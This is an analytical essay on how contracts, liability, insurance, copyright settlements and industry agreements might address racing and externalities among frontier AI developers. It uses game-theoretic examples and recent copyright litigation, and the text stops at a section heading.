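# Private Markets and AI Collective Action Problems: What Contracts, Insurance and Industry Agreements Can and Cannot Do

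## Why AI developers' incentives diverge from shared interests, and what a private remedy needs

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains from a bigger catch, but when every boat catches more, the fish run out. Many researchers see the same pattern in artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, known as frontier developers or labs, build the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab that releases a stronger model sooner wins customers and investors, and each month it spends on safety tests gives rivals a chance to overtake it.

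Governments commonly respond to such problems by setting up a regulator. Private remedies instead work through contracts, insurance, paid inspection, rules in a company's own charter, competition for staff and customers, or agreements between rivals. The state still has to enforce contracts, but no official decides how much safety is enough. Since 1960, economists have debated how much such remedies can achieve, mostly using examples about cattle, smoke and river water, and much of their analysis applies to AI.

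### Three problems under one name

Talk of an "AI race" tends to run together three problems that have different victims.

Rivalry between developers harms the developers themselves. All of them would earn more if they all worked carefully, but each can do better for itself by hurrying.

Harm to outsiders is a separate problem, because it would occur even if there were only one AI company. Such harm is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Someone who loses her savings to a fraud that a stranger ran with an AI model bears an externality if she never bought anything from the model's maker.

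AI companies also share a reputation. A disaster at one company could lead to lost customers and hostile laws for all of them, even the careful ones. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers such an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. A lab that skimps on precautions keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage. Economists call this free riding, because the lab benefits from a good name that others pay to maintain. Safety research also invites free riding, because a method that one lab pays to discover soon helps its competitors. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds all of these pressures in the frontier industry, along with a race for market share that pulls research money away from safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), likewise treats race dynamics and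 collective action problems as separate factors that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

Suppose a disaster at either of two labs would damage both labs' reputations, costing each of them 10. One lab can spend 1.5 to cut the chance of a disaster on its own premises by ten percentage points. This saves that lab 1 on average and saves its rival another 1. Together they would gain 0.5, but the lab that pays would lose 0.5, so it does not pay. Neither lab is trying to beat the other here, and a promise to share the cost would solve the problem. The labs' interest in a good reputation also partly matches the public's interest, but only for harms that people notice and blame on AI, which leaves out slow or untraceable ones.

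### Two labs and a penalty

In this example of rivalry, two equally strong labs each choose to be careful or fast. A careful lab finishes its safety tests before it releases a model, and a fast lab skips most of them. The table shows illustrative profits, with Lab A's listed first.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Lab A fast** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

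If Lab B is careful, Lab A earns 6 by being careful too and 8 by being fast. If Lab B is fast, Lab A earns 2 by being careful and 3 by being fast. Lab A therefore earns more by being fast whatever Lab B does, which makes being fast its dominant strategy. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and each earns 3, although each could have had 6. Neither lab has miscalculated, so explaining the problem to their chief executives would not solve it.

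This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a preliminary paper that applies the idea to AI, gives two conditions that are enough to produce it: each player must do better by defecting than by cooperating, and everyone must do better when all cooperate than when none do.

Suppose a lab that goes fast is certain to lose an amount F. Against a careful rival, it now earns 8 − F, which is less than the 6 it would earn by being careful if F exceeds 2. Against a fast rival, it earns 3 − F, which is less than the 2 it would earn by being careful if F exceeds 1. Any certain penalty above 2 therefore makes careful the better choice in both cases. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each lab does better by doing the opposite of the other, so one races while the other holds back. The labs could create the penalty without a government by each depositing money with a bank,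 under a contract that makes any lab that skips its tests forfeit its deposit.

The main difficulty is that cheating may go undetected, and the less likely detection is, the larger the penalty must be. If inspectors catch a cheat only half the time, the penalty must exceed 4, because a lab weighs an even chance of losing 4 as a loss of 2. If they catch one cheat in ten, it must exceed 20, which may be more than the lab has. A lab that owns only the 8 it earned against a careful rival can forfeit at most 8, which deters it only if the chance of detection is better than one in four.

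How well the example fits real companies depends largely on the payoff of 8 to a lone fast lab. Suppose that customers distrust a rushed model, so that a lone fast lab earns only 5. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival (6 against 5), while being fast remains the best reply to a fast one (3 against 2). Each lab would be careful if it could be sure the other would be, so the two need reassurance rather than a penalty. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races in both forms. Dasdan's claim that AI developers face the dilemma is conditional on the payoffs satisfying the two inequalities. The example also covers only one round, but real labs meet repeatedly, and fear of a rival's later response may keep a lab careful without any contract.

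### What the labs' best deal leaves out

That table does not include outsiders. We can add them, along with a third option for each lab, which is to go slow. A slow lab tests carefully and also limits how quickly its models become more capable. If both labs are slow, each earns 5. Outsiders lose 20 if both labs are fast, 5 if both are careful and 1 if both are slow.

| Both labs are | Labs' joint profit | Outsiders' loss | Total for society |
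|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 20 | −14 |
| Careful | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Slow | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Without an agreement, the labs choose fast, and society as a whole loses 14. If they can make a binding agreement, they will choose careful, which gives them a combined payoff of 12. This also cuts outsiders' loss from 20 to 5, although they had no say in the agreement. Slow is best for society as a whole, with a total of 9, but the labs have no reason to agree on it because moving from careful to slow would reduce their combined payoff by 2. Even an agreement that completely ended the rivalry between labs would therefore not produce the best outcome for society.

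The table leaves out the people who use AI models and would have to wait longer for better ones. If their loss from the delay exceeded 2, careful would again be the best choice for society. So whether the labs' agreement falls short depends on how the harm to outsiders compares with what everyone else gives up to prevent it.

### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase started from that comparison in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Most economists of the time, following Arthur Pigou, would have taxed a polluter or made it liable. Coase replied that such harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours from the factory hurts the factory. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

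His main illustration concerns a cattle-raiser whose animals stray into a neighbour's crops. A herd of two steers destroys 3 tons a year, a herd of three destroys 6, and a ton is worth a dollar. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, a third steer costs him $3, and he keeps it only if it brings in more than $3 after his other costs. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the third steer, so keeping it means forgoing $3. The third steer costs him $3 in both cases, so the herd is the same size and the law determines only who pays whom.

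*Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2020) gives a short proof that bargaining leads to the same level of a harmful activity whether the polluter or the victim holds the legal right. Let h be the amount of the activity, P(h) its value to the polluter and V(h) the victim's well-being, which falls as h rises. A polluter who ignores the victim picks h*, the level that maximizes P(h). The best level for the two together maximizes P(h) + V(h) and is lower than h*. If the victim has the right to forbid the activity, she can sell permission for at most what it is worth to the polluter, P(h) − P(0), so she chooses h to maximize V(h) + P(h) − P(0). If the polluter has the right instead, she must pay him what he gives up, P(h*) − P(h), so she chooses h to maximize V(h) + P(h) − P(h*). Because P(0) and P(h*) are constants, both expressions peak at the same h, the one that is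 best for the two together.

Deryugina and colleagues list five assumptions that the proof needs. Payments must not change how much either side values the activity. Both sides must be rational and know each other's gains and losses. People must value a right the same whether or not they already hold it, and bargaining must cost nothing. All five presuppose that somebody clearly holds the right because, as Coase pointed out, people cannot trade rights that the law has not yet assigned.

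According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), Coase used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to embarrass Pigou's followers, not to prove a theorem, and about two-thirds of his 1960 article deals with a world in which bargaining is expensive. George Stigler named the theorem in a 1966 textbook, and dozens of versions have circulated since, some of which contradict others. In the version Medema defends, rational parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient result, whoever starts with the rights. The stronger claim, that they will reach the same result whoever starts with the rights, holds only under further conditions. One is that lack of wealth does not stop people from expressing what things are worth to them. That condition matters a good deal for AI, because if outsiders have to pay labs to slow down, poor people's losses count only up to what they can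 afford to offer, whereas the same losses count in full if outsiders hold the right.

Coasean bargaining, in which those who cause an externality and those it harms settle it by private payment, would in principle fix the problem in the table above. When the labs go from careful to slow, outsiders gain 4 and the labs lose 2, so both sides benefit if outsiders pay the labs any amount between 2 and 4. With a payment of 3, the labs have 13 instead of 12, and outsiders are down 4 instead of 5. If the law made the labs pay for all the harm they did, two labs acting together would net 7 by being careful and 9 by being slow, so they would go slow without anyone paying them. Full liability might even end the race, since damages can replace the penalty as long as a fast lab always owes over 2 more than a careful one would.

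### Transaction costs, free riders and hold-outs

But bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing terms, checking compliance and enforcing the deal. Coase called their absence "a very unrealistic assumption" and thought that they often prevent deals that would otherwise go ahead. In the example, the bargain to go slow creates a net gain of only 2, so nobody will strike it if gathering millions of outsiders, collecting their money and watching the labs costs more than that. The outcome then depends on the law's starting point, with labs going slow if they owe damages and staying careful if they don't.

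Companies can avoid such costs by merging. A single owner of both labs would choose careful, because 12 is the most the pair can earn, and would have no contract to police. Coase saw firms in general as a way to replace bargains with a manager's orders. But no company can merge with everyone its products might hurt. Coase thought it particularly likely that government regulation could help where very many people are harmed, as with city smoke, but he warned that regulation has its own costs and errors.

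The evidence from real bargains fits Coase's theorem fairly well. In the first laboratory test of the theorem, published in 1982, Hoffman and Spitzer gave one participant the right to choose the payoffs and let the others negotiate. Deryugina and colleagues report that 89.5 per cent of the 114 decisions were efficient when everyone knew the payoffs and one person held the right, and that success fell substantially when information was limited or two people shared control. The experimenter enforced every contract, whereas bargainers outside the laboratory have to arrange enforcement themselves.

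Outside the laboratory, successful bargains tend to involve one rich party and a few identifiable others. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, at well above market value, after residents complained about ash from its power station and their lawyers threatened to sue. The mineral water company Vittel pays 26 farmers near its spring to use less fertiliser. Deryugina and colleagues find that when it is unclear who holds the right, the parties often go to court instead of bargaining, and that disputes over whether the polluter may pollute at all are a major reason. A frontier developer can often identify its customers, but seldom the people whom a stranger might harm with its model.

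Having many parties obstructs a deal by more than the added expense of contacting them. Suppose there are 100 outsiders and the labs are free to do as they like. A payment of 3 to make the labs go slow comes to 0.03 per person, and each person gains 0.04 from it. But each can reason that the deal will probably succeed or fail without their 0.03, and keep the money. If enough people do this, the offer never reaches 2. If the rights are reversed, the labs need the consent of all 100 people to operate even slowly. Each person loses only 0.01 but knows that their signature is indispensable. If everyone asks for 0.1, the total is 10, which takes the labs' entire profit. Later writers call this the hold-out problem. *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli 2009) separates the two failures by the side of the market on which they occur. Free riders are buyers who will not pay for a public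 good, and the usual answer to them is taxation. Hold-outs are sellers who refuse to part with something, like the last householder on the route of a new road. Governments overcome them by compulsory purchase, which, like taxation, is a power that private parties lack.

Many treatments of the Coase theorem overlook the fact that people can choose whether to take part in a bargain. Dixit and Olson's *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* divides the process into two stages. People first decide individually whether to take part, and those who do then bargain at no cost. In a simple model of a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from, the results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even a very small bargaining cost undermines the efficient result. Hong and Lim (2016) tested this game in an experiment with student volunteers. The outcomes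 fell short of full efficiency, though by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, and the gap between prediction and behaviour was widest in larger groups. This suggests that people are somewhat more cooperative than the theory allows, but an experiment on students is weak evidence about how companies with shareholders would behave.

The same logic applies to a pact among labs. If two labs sign and a third of equal strength stays out, the third benefits from its rivals' caution while profiting from going fast. The signatories are then in the position of the careful lab that earns 2, so they will soon abandon the pact.

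### A developer with no rival

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines whether the problem would remain without a race by modelling a single developer with no rivals. The developer sells an AI system to households over two periods, and nobody knows at the outset how harmful it is. Buyers may suffer from their own use, and every household, buyer or not, suffers from others' use in proportion to the number of users. In the first period the developer can sell to everyone or to a limited sample. A larger sample makes the developer more likely to learn how harmful the system is, up to a size at which it is certain to learn. In the second period the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the product.

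This developer sometimes tests its system even though no law requires it to. It does so when the public harm it expects to bear itself from each copy sold exceeds the price of a copy, which equals the system's usefulness minus the harm a buyer fears from her own use. Each early sale is then a loss, but the developer makes a few to gain information. Voluntary testing can therefore happen only if the developer bears some of the public harm or buyers fear harm to themselves. A developer that bears none of the harm, and whose customers would pay something for the product despite their fears, releases it to everyone at once. This fits Trout's finding that insurers have less to improve where a company's own customers are the victims, because the market already pushes the company towards care.

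A planner who counts everyone's losses would test in more cases than a developer does, but on fewer people. In an example with 1,000 households, a price of 10, and a developer who feels the harm exactly as one household does, the developer releases the product to everyone without a test as long as the expected harm to each household from one more user is below 10. The planner adds up the harm to all 1,001 sufferers, so its limit is about 0.01. Between those two figures, the developer skips a test that the planner would run. Where both would test, the developer uses a larger sample because it disregards most of the harm that the test itself does. After the test, it also sells some products that the planner would withdraw. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is optimistic about the risks, which widens all of these gaps.

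In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which Guerreiro and colleagues interpret as voluntary testing of this kind. They recall that people often found such restraint implausible when they first presented the paper. The release shows that such restraint does happen, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic tested as cautiously as a planner would have.

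In the model, making the developer liable for all the harm that households actually suffer leads it to the planner's decisions, provided that the two agree about the risks. When they disagree, this result no longer holds. A developer that sincerely believes its product is harmless expects to pay nothing, so it releases the product whatever the scale of damages. A charge on expected harm, paid in advance, would have to account for the developer's private opinion, which the developer can misreport to pay less. If damages can never exceed sales revenue, liability fails even when everyone agrees about the risks, because the developer ignores any harm it could not pay for. A compulsory test followed by official approval or withdrawal does reach the best outcome.

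That is a strong result against purely private remedies, but part of it follows from two assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the planner's beliefs, and they assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the optimists turn out to be right, a compulsory test delays a good product and brings little benefit. However, the model also overstates private incentives to test, because its developer has no competitors and so loses only some sales while it tests. A second lab would presumably make voluntary testing more costly.

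### Six conditions

Six conditions cover the points at which private arrangements can break down. Not every remedy must fully meet all six. For example, a pact among labs can end their rivalry without giving outsiders any claim, and a scheme to compensate outsiders can work while the labs keep racing.

1. The people who suffer the harm have an enforceable claim. Otherwise they must pay for their own protection, and a lab that owes nothing has no reason of its own to prefer slow to careful.

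2. Somebody can measure the loss and attribute it to a particular company. Crop damage comes in tons, from a herd with an owner. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that the social harm of AI may be difficult to quantify and to link to one model or developer, and political polarisation, one of their examples, has no market price.

3. The responsible party can pay. A company that owes more in damages than its assets can cover is, in the lawyers' phrase, judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

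4. Others can observe whether the parties comply. The penalty that keeps two labs careful doubles when inspectors miss half of the cheating, and it soon passes what a lab could pay.

5. Everyone able to defeat the arrangement is inside it. That includes the rival who would profit from staying out and the hold-out whose consent the others cannot do without. A company too weak to threaten the members can stay outside harmlessly.

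6. The law permits the arrangement and enforces it. Courts have to uphold the contract, as the experimenter did for Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects, and they must not strike it down as a conspiracy. An agreement between competitors to release products more slowly can look, to a judge, very much like an agreement to restrict supply.

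## Copyright indemnities, settlements and licences

Private arrangements are more developed for copyright than for most other harms from AI. Developers train their models on books, articles, pictures and music, often without asking the owners, and the models sometimes reproduce parts of these works. Unlike most people whom AI might harm, the owners hold a legal right that long predates AI, and US law sets a range of damages for each work copied. Private bargains should therefore have a better chance of dealing with AI's side effects in copyright than in other areas.

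### Why sellers took on their customers' copyright risk

An author may sue a company that publishes text or code from an AI model if the output resembles the author's work. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from such a suit. Microsoft offered one to businesses that pay for Copilot, its family of AI assistants (Smith and Nowbar, 2023, *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*). If anyone sues one of these businesses for copyright infringement over its use of Copilot or the output, Microsoft will defend it and pay any judgment or settlement. In November 2023 Microsoft extended the promise to businesses that use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

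Customers must keep the built-in filters on and must not try to produce infringing material or feed in material they have no right to use. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*, the promise did not cover trademark claims, free versions or assistants that customers built for themselves in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets further conditions for Azure customers. Their product must give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright, and they must test whether it reproduces other people's work and keep the results. If the product generates open-ended text, they must also run one filter that blocks known protected passages and another that blocks attempts to trick the model. To claim the indemnity, a customer must prove that it met all these conditions.

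These conditions limit moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. The indemnity also gives the seller a reason to take care. Suppose 1,000 customers each face $100 a year in expected copyright losses, and a filter that halves those losses costs $20,000. No customer would spend $20,000 to save $50, but a seller that bears everyone's losses would build the filter because it would save $50,000.

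Business customers were already worried about infringement claims, which Smith and Nowbar give as the reason for the promise. Microsoft had defended customers against patent claims for roughly two decades, so the arrangement was familiar. The likely loss was also fairly small. US law caps statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving actual loss, at $150,000 per work. Directions on Microsoft (2023) reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot would cost $360 per user per year. At that price, a customer with 1,000 users would pay $360,000 a year, more than twice the maximum statutory damages for one work.

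Within months, companies from OpenAI to Adobe offered similar promises. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, say that indemnities became a competitive requirement because they credibly signal quality, and that smaller vendors bought insurance so they could offer them too. All three have ties to a company that develops standards for AI insurance. Their explanation is plausible, but companies can easily copy a promise that seldom costs them anything, so its rapid spread is weak evidence that the products improved.

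The author whose work the model copied is not a party to the customer's indemnity. If the vendor's filters work, the model produces fewer copies, and an author who wins can collect from a vendor that has the money. But the vendor also has far better lawyers than most of its customers. The indemnity pays authors nothing for the use of their books in training.

### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

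The largest payment to authors so far arose from piracy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Anthropic's models. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, meaning copying that US law permits without the owner's consent, but that downloading pirated books from two online collections, LibGen and PiLiMi, was not. Alsup then allowed the owners of the pirated books to sue together as a class, and the two sides agreed to settle in August, before the trial.

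The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about $122 million goes to legal fees, administration and other costs, leaving about $3,127 for each claimed work. The Authors Guild expected the first instalment, $2,203.56 per work, to go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

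Anthropic could have lost far more at trial. The lowest statutory award for ordinary infringement is $750 per work, or $362 million for the whole list. The maximum is $150,000 per work, or $72 billion in total. The settlement is about four times the minimum total and 2 per cent of the maximum.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over past piracy and copying, including copying for training. They kept any claims about what the models produce and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies, and it stated that it had trained none of its commercially released language models on the two collections. Some objectors asked for a licensing scheme, but the court held that this went beyond the settlement. The $3,000 is therefore the price of ending a piracy dispute, not a market price for training on a book, which on Alsup's reasoning could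 be as low as the cost of one lawful copy.

The class action overcame both the free riding and the hold-outs that obstruct bargains among many people. The lawyers' fees came out of the common fund, so every owner who shared in the settlement also helped pay for it. The settlement also bound everyone who did not opt out by a deadline, and the owners of only 1,802 works did so in time. The costs come to about $278 per claimed work, and hardly any lawyer would take on a single author's case for that amount. Private parties could not have done this by contract, because only a court could bind half a million absent owners. The same court cut the lawyers' requested fee from $187.5 million to about $101.6 million.

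### Bargaining over an unsettled right

US law has not settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. Alsup's fair-use ruling on training applies only to the three named plaintiffs. In the same month another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a very different purpose. The authors needed strong evidence of harm to their market and had produced none, so other authors may do better.

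The first federal appeals court to address AI training ruled the other way in September 2026. Ross, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on questions that contractors drew from Westlaw's headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. But Ross's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions and did not write new text, so the ruling does not decide cases about chatbots.

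Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will take up that case next. The suits before Stein include those that the Authors Guild and the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI in 2023. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outside parties. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), the two sides finished their written arguments in November 2026, and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

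An owner has a weaker negotiating position when its legal right is unsettled. Suppose a developer has trained on a publisher's 10,000 books. The publisher would win $30 million in court if the law is on its side, and each party would spend $5 million on the case. Any settlement will fall between what the publisher expects to gain from suing and what the developer expects to lose.

| Publisher's chance of winning | Least the publisher accepts | Most the developer pays |
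|---|---|---|
| Both think 50% | $10 million | $20 million |
| Both think 10% | Nothing, as suing would lose it $2 million | $8 million, if it expects a suit |
| Publisher thinks 80%, developer thinks 20% | $19 million | $11 million |

In the first case, any fee between $10 million and $20 million suits both sides. In the second, the publisher cannot credibly threaten to sue, so the developer has no reason to offer anything. In the third, no deal is possible, and the two sides will spend a combined $10 million on lawyers. An author who could recover $3,000 in damages for a single book cannot credibly threaten to sue alone, even if the law is certain.

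A court ruling would reduce this uncertainty for every owner and developer, but the parties to the case pay for it. They often do better by settling, as happened in *Bartz*. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* describes that case as closing without a precedent for the rest of the industry. Private settlements therefore provide too little legal clarity, which is a public good.

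### Licences, one by one and in bulk

Large copyright owners have still sold licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, cites deals between the *New York Times* and Amazon, between Getty Images and Perplexity, and between the publisher Axel Springer and OpenAI. It also cites deals in which Stability AI, a generative AI developer, agreed to build music-making tools with Universal and with Warner. The parties to such deals rarely publish the price, so it is hard for smaller owners to know how much to charge.

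These deals also serve as evidence in court. A judge deciding on fair use considers whether the copying harms the market for the work, and the Copyright Alliance argues that a robust market in training licences already exists. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) counters in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that licences bought to gain access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market. So a developer that pays for a training licence may strengthen the case against itself, which is a reason to pay for something else, such as access to an archive. The trades may therefore help to decide who holds the right, which in Coase's account the law assigns before the parties trade.

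Sag also argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, which is hard to dispute if every owner must sign a separate contract with every developer. With 500,000 authors and ten developers, that would take 5 million contracts. Collective licensing reduces the number. A collecting society signs up many owners, sells one licence covering all their works and divides the income, as societies have long done for songwriters. The same authors and developers would then need 500,010 contracts, one each with the society. If each contract costs $50 to arrange, the total falls from $250 million to about $25 million.

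A collecting society still has to find the copyright owners, which is much easier for books than for web pages. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement could use book numbers, copyright registrations and contact details from more than 170 publishers. Nobody keeps comparable records of the people who wrote forum posts. Sag's objection is therefore much stronger for the open web than for books or recorded music.

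Dividing the money is also difficult. A music society can count how often a radio station plays a song, but there is no agreed way to measure how much one book contributed to a model. The Anthropic settlement paid the same amount for every title, which is cheap to administer but gives the owners of the most valuable works a reason to stay out and negotiate alone. A society that sets one price for thousands of competing owners also resembles a cartel, and the two largest American societies for songwriters, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under antitrust decrees since 1941.

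### Would defined rights be enough?

Wernick argues in *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* that AI's harms have no price because people have no defined rights against developers, especially over their personal data. "Define the rights and the rest follows," Wernick writes. Millions of small owners cannot each negotiate, but class actions and collecting societies can act for them once they have rights to pool.

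The book cases partly support this. Anthropic agreed to pay about two months after a judge ruled that its piracy was not fair use, whereas litigation over training has continued since 2023. The class action also reached an unusually high share of the owners. Typically, only about 10 per cent of those eligible make a claim. But although copyright is already a defined right, with statutory damages and a public register, courts still have to work out what it covers case by case. Personal data have no such register, so a class action over them would be harder to organise.

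Many authors got nothing from the settlement. It covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. Some authors lost out because their publishers had failed to register their books, and Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for this. Where a publisher still holds the rights, the default is for author and publisher to split the money equally. Writer Beware calculates that Bloomsbury will receive about $21 million for 14,087 titles. Small rights owners need intermediaries to bargain at all, and those intermediaries keep part of the money.

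Authors may also lose income when no model copies their work. If AI-written novels flood the market, human novelists sell fewer books, a harm that the plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation call market dilution. Sag considers individual rights a poor fit for such collective harms. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) objects that a rule against dilution would extend beyond AI and that authors too need the freedom to build on existing work. A new right therefore takes something from other people, which is Coase's point that protecting one side harms the other.

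Most of the harms that worry safety researchers do not involve property that a developer needs to license. Someone who loses her savings to an AI-assisted fraud may have a claim against the fraudster, but she cannot refuse the developer permission in advance, as a publisher can.

### Copyright and the six conditions

| Condition | Customer indemnities | Anthropic settlement | Training licences |
|---|---|---|---|
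| Enforceable claim | Yes, under the contract | Yes, for registered books | Unsettled |
| Measurable loss, traceable to a company | Yes, the cost of a lawsuit | Yes, a list of works and a flat sum | Only roughly |
| Ability to pay | Yes, for large sellers | Yes, in instalments | Yes, for large developers |
| Observable compliance | Mostly, through tests and filter settings | Only with a court's help | Rarely |
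| Everyone who matters is inside | Yes, two parties are enough | Nearly | No |
| Legal permission and enforcement | Yes | Yes, with a judge's approval | Depends on fair use and antitrust law |

Anthropic's ability to pay was less secure than it appears from the table. It could pay the settlement in four instalments over about two years, and part of the schedule depended on its fundraising. A jury award near the $72 billion maximum would have been much harder to pay.

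Copyright owners also could not see what Anthropic had downloaded. Their lawyers established the full extent of it through discovery, in which US courts make each side hand over evidence. An author who suspects that a model was trained on her book cannot use discovery until she sues.

Licences most clearly fail the fifth condition. A developer that pays for its training material has higher costs than a rival that relies on fair use, which puts it at a disadvantage much like that of a careful lab competing against a fast one. A ruling that training requires permission would remove that disadvantage among companies within reach of US courts. It would not give them a reason to test their models more carefully, because a developer can license every book it uses and still release a dangerous model.

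## Liability insurance for AI developers

A liability insurer promises, for a yearly premium, to pay the damages its client owes other people. Someone who loses her savings to an AI-assisted fraud has no contract with the AI's developer, but if a court held the developer responsible, its insurer would pay her. The insurer therefore wants fewer accidents and gains nothing when its client releases a model a month ahead of a rival.

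### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can inspect a company before selling it a policy, demand safeguards, charge less for good practice and refuse to cover reckless companies. While the policy runs, it can monitor the company and refuse to renew unless problems are fixed. After an accident, it can refuse to pay if the company broke the policy's terms. A safeguard that saves more in premiums than it costs is worth buying, even if no law requires it.

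Insurers have promoted safety in other industries. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits fire insurers with encouraging brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and car insurers with paying for crash ratings after the Second World War. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that fire underwriters founded the association that still drafts many American fire codes.

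An insurer may also pay for research that no client would fund alone. If a new safety method costs 1.5 and would cut expected claims against each of two labs by 1, neither lab will pay for it alone, but an insurer that covers both will. If each lab has its own insurer, the free riding returns, because each insurer would rather let the other pay. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the frontier labs, ideally a mutual that they own.

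### A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes

Suppose an AI company has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and extra care costing $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The expected loss would fall from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, so society would gain $5 billion a year for $1 billion spent.

The judgment-proof problem arises when a company could cause more harm than its assets can cover. A company with $50 billion of assets cannot lose more than that, so taking care cuts its own expected loss only from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. It would not spend $1 billion on care to save $0.25 billion. Larger damages would not change its decision, because even a $10 trillion award would cost it the same $50 billion.

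The precaution is worth its cost to the company only if the company has at least $200 billion to lose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at about $131 billion, which would make the precaution worth $0.66 billion a year. Shareholders also stand to lose the company's future profits, so a company that investors value at $400 billion would take the precaution without any insurance. But it would pay no more than $2 billion a year to halve the risk, even though halving it is worth $5 billion to society.

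The company with $50 billion has no reason to insure itself voluntarily either. A $200 billion policy would still leave $800 billion in victims' claims, so the company would go bankrupt anyway and would have gained nothing from the large premiums it paid. This is the reason for the proposal to make insurance compulsory.

### Compulsory cover and moral hazard

An insurer that breaks even charges a premium equal to the claims it expects. The table shows this premium for the same company under different rules.

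| Compulsory cover | Premium without care | Premium with care | Saving from care | Does $1 billion of care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, insurer can see the care | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| $300 billion, insurer can see the care | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| $300 billion, insurer cannot see the care | $3 billion | $3 billion | Nothing | No |

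Above $200 billion of cover, the saving on premiums alone is enough to justify the cost of taking care. If we also count the $50 billion of its own that the company would lose, $150 billion of cover is enough. But if the insurer can't tell careful clients from careless ones, no amount of cover is enough to justify that cost.

Insurance can leave the public worse off through moral hazard, because an insured company has less reason to prevent harm. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of owing $20 billion, which it could pay, and a precaution costing $0.5 billion a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the company takes the precaution because it cuts its expected liability by $1 billion a year. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the precaution saves the company nothing, so the company stops taking it and expected harm doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion a year.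 Insurers limit moral hazard by making clients pay the first part of any loss. In this example, that part would have to exceed $10 billion for the precaution to be worth its cost to the company.

Insurers that cannot observe how careful their customers are also lose the careful ones. Suppose a careful lab can expect $1 billion a year in claims and a careless lab $3 billion. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each $2 billion. The careful lab is better off leaving, and the careless lab's premium then rises to $3 billion. Economists call this adverse selection. Compulsory insurance keeps the careful lab in the market but makes it pay $1 billion a year towards its rival's risks.

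Whether insurance can slow a race likewise depends on how much more fast labs pay than careful ones. In the earlier example of two labs choosing between careful and fast, charging the same premium for either choice lowers every payoff equally, so fast remains the better choice. Charging a fast lab over 2 more than a careful one would make careful the better choice, as the penalty does.

### What insurers would cover in 2026

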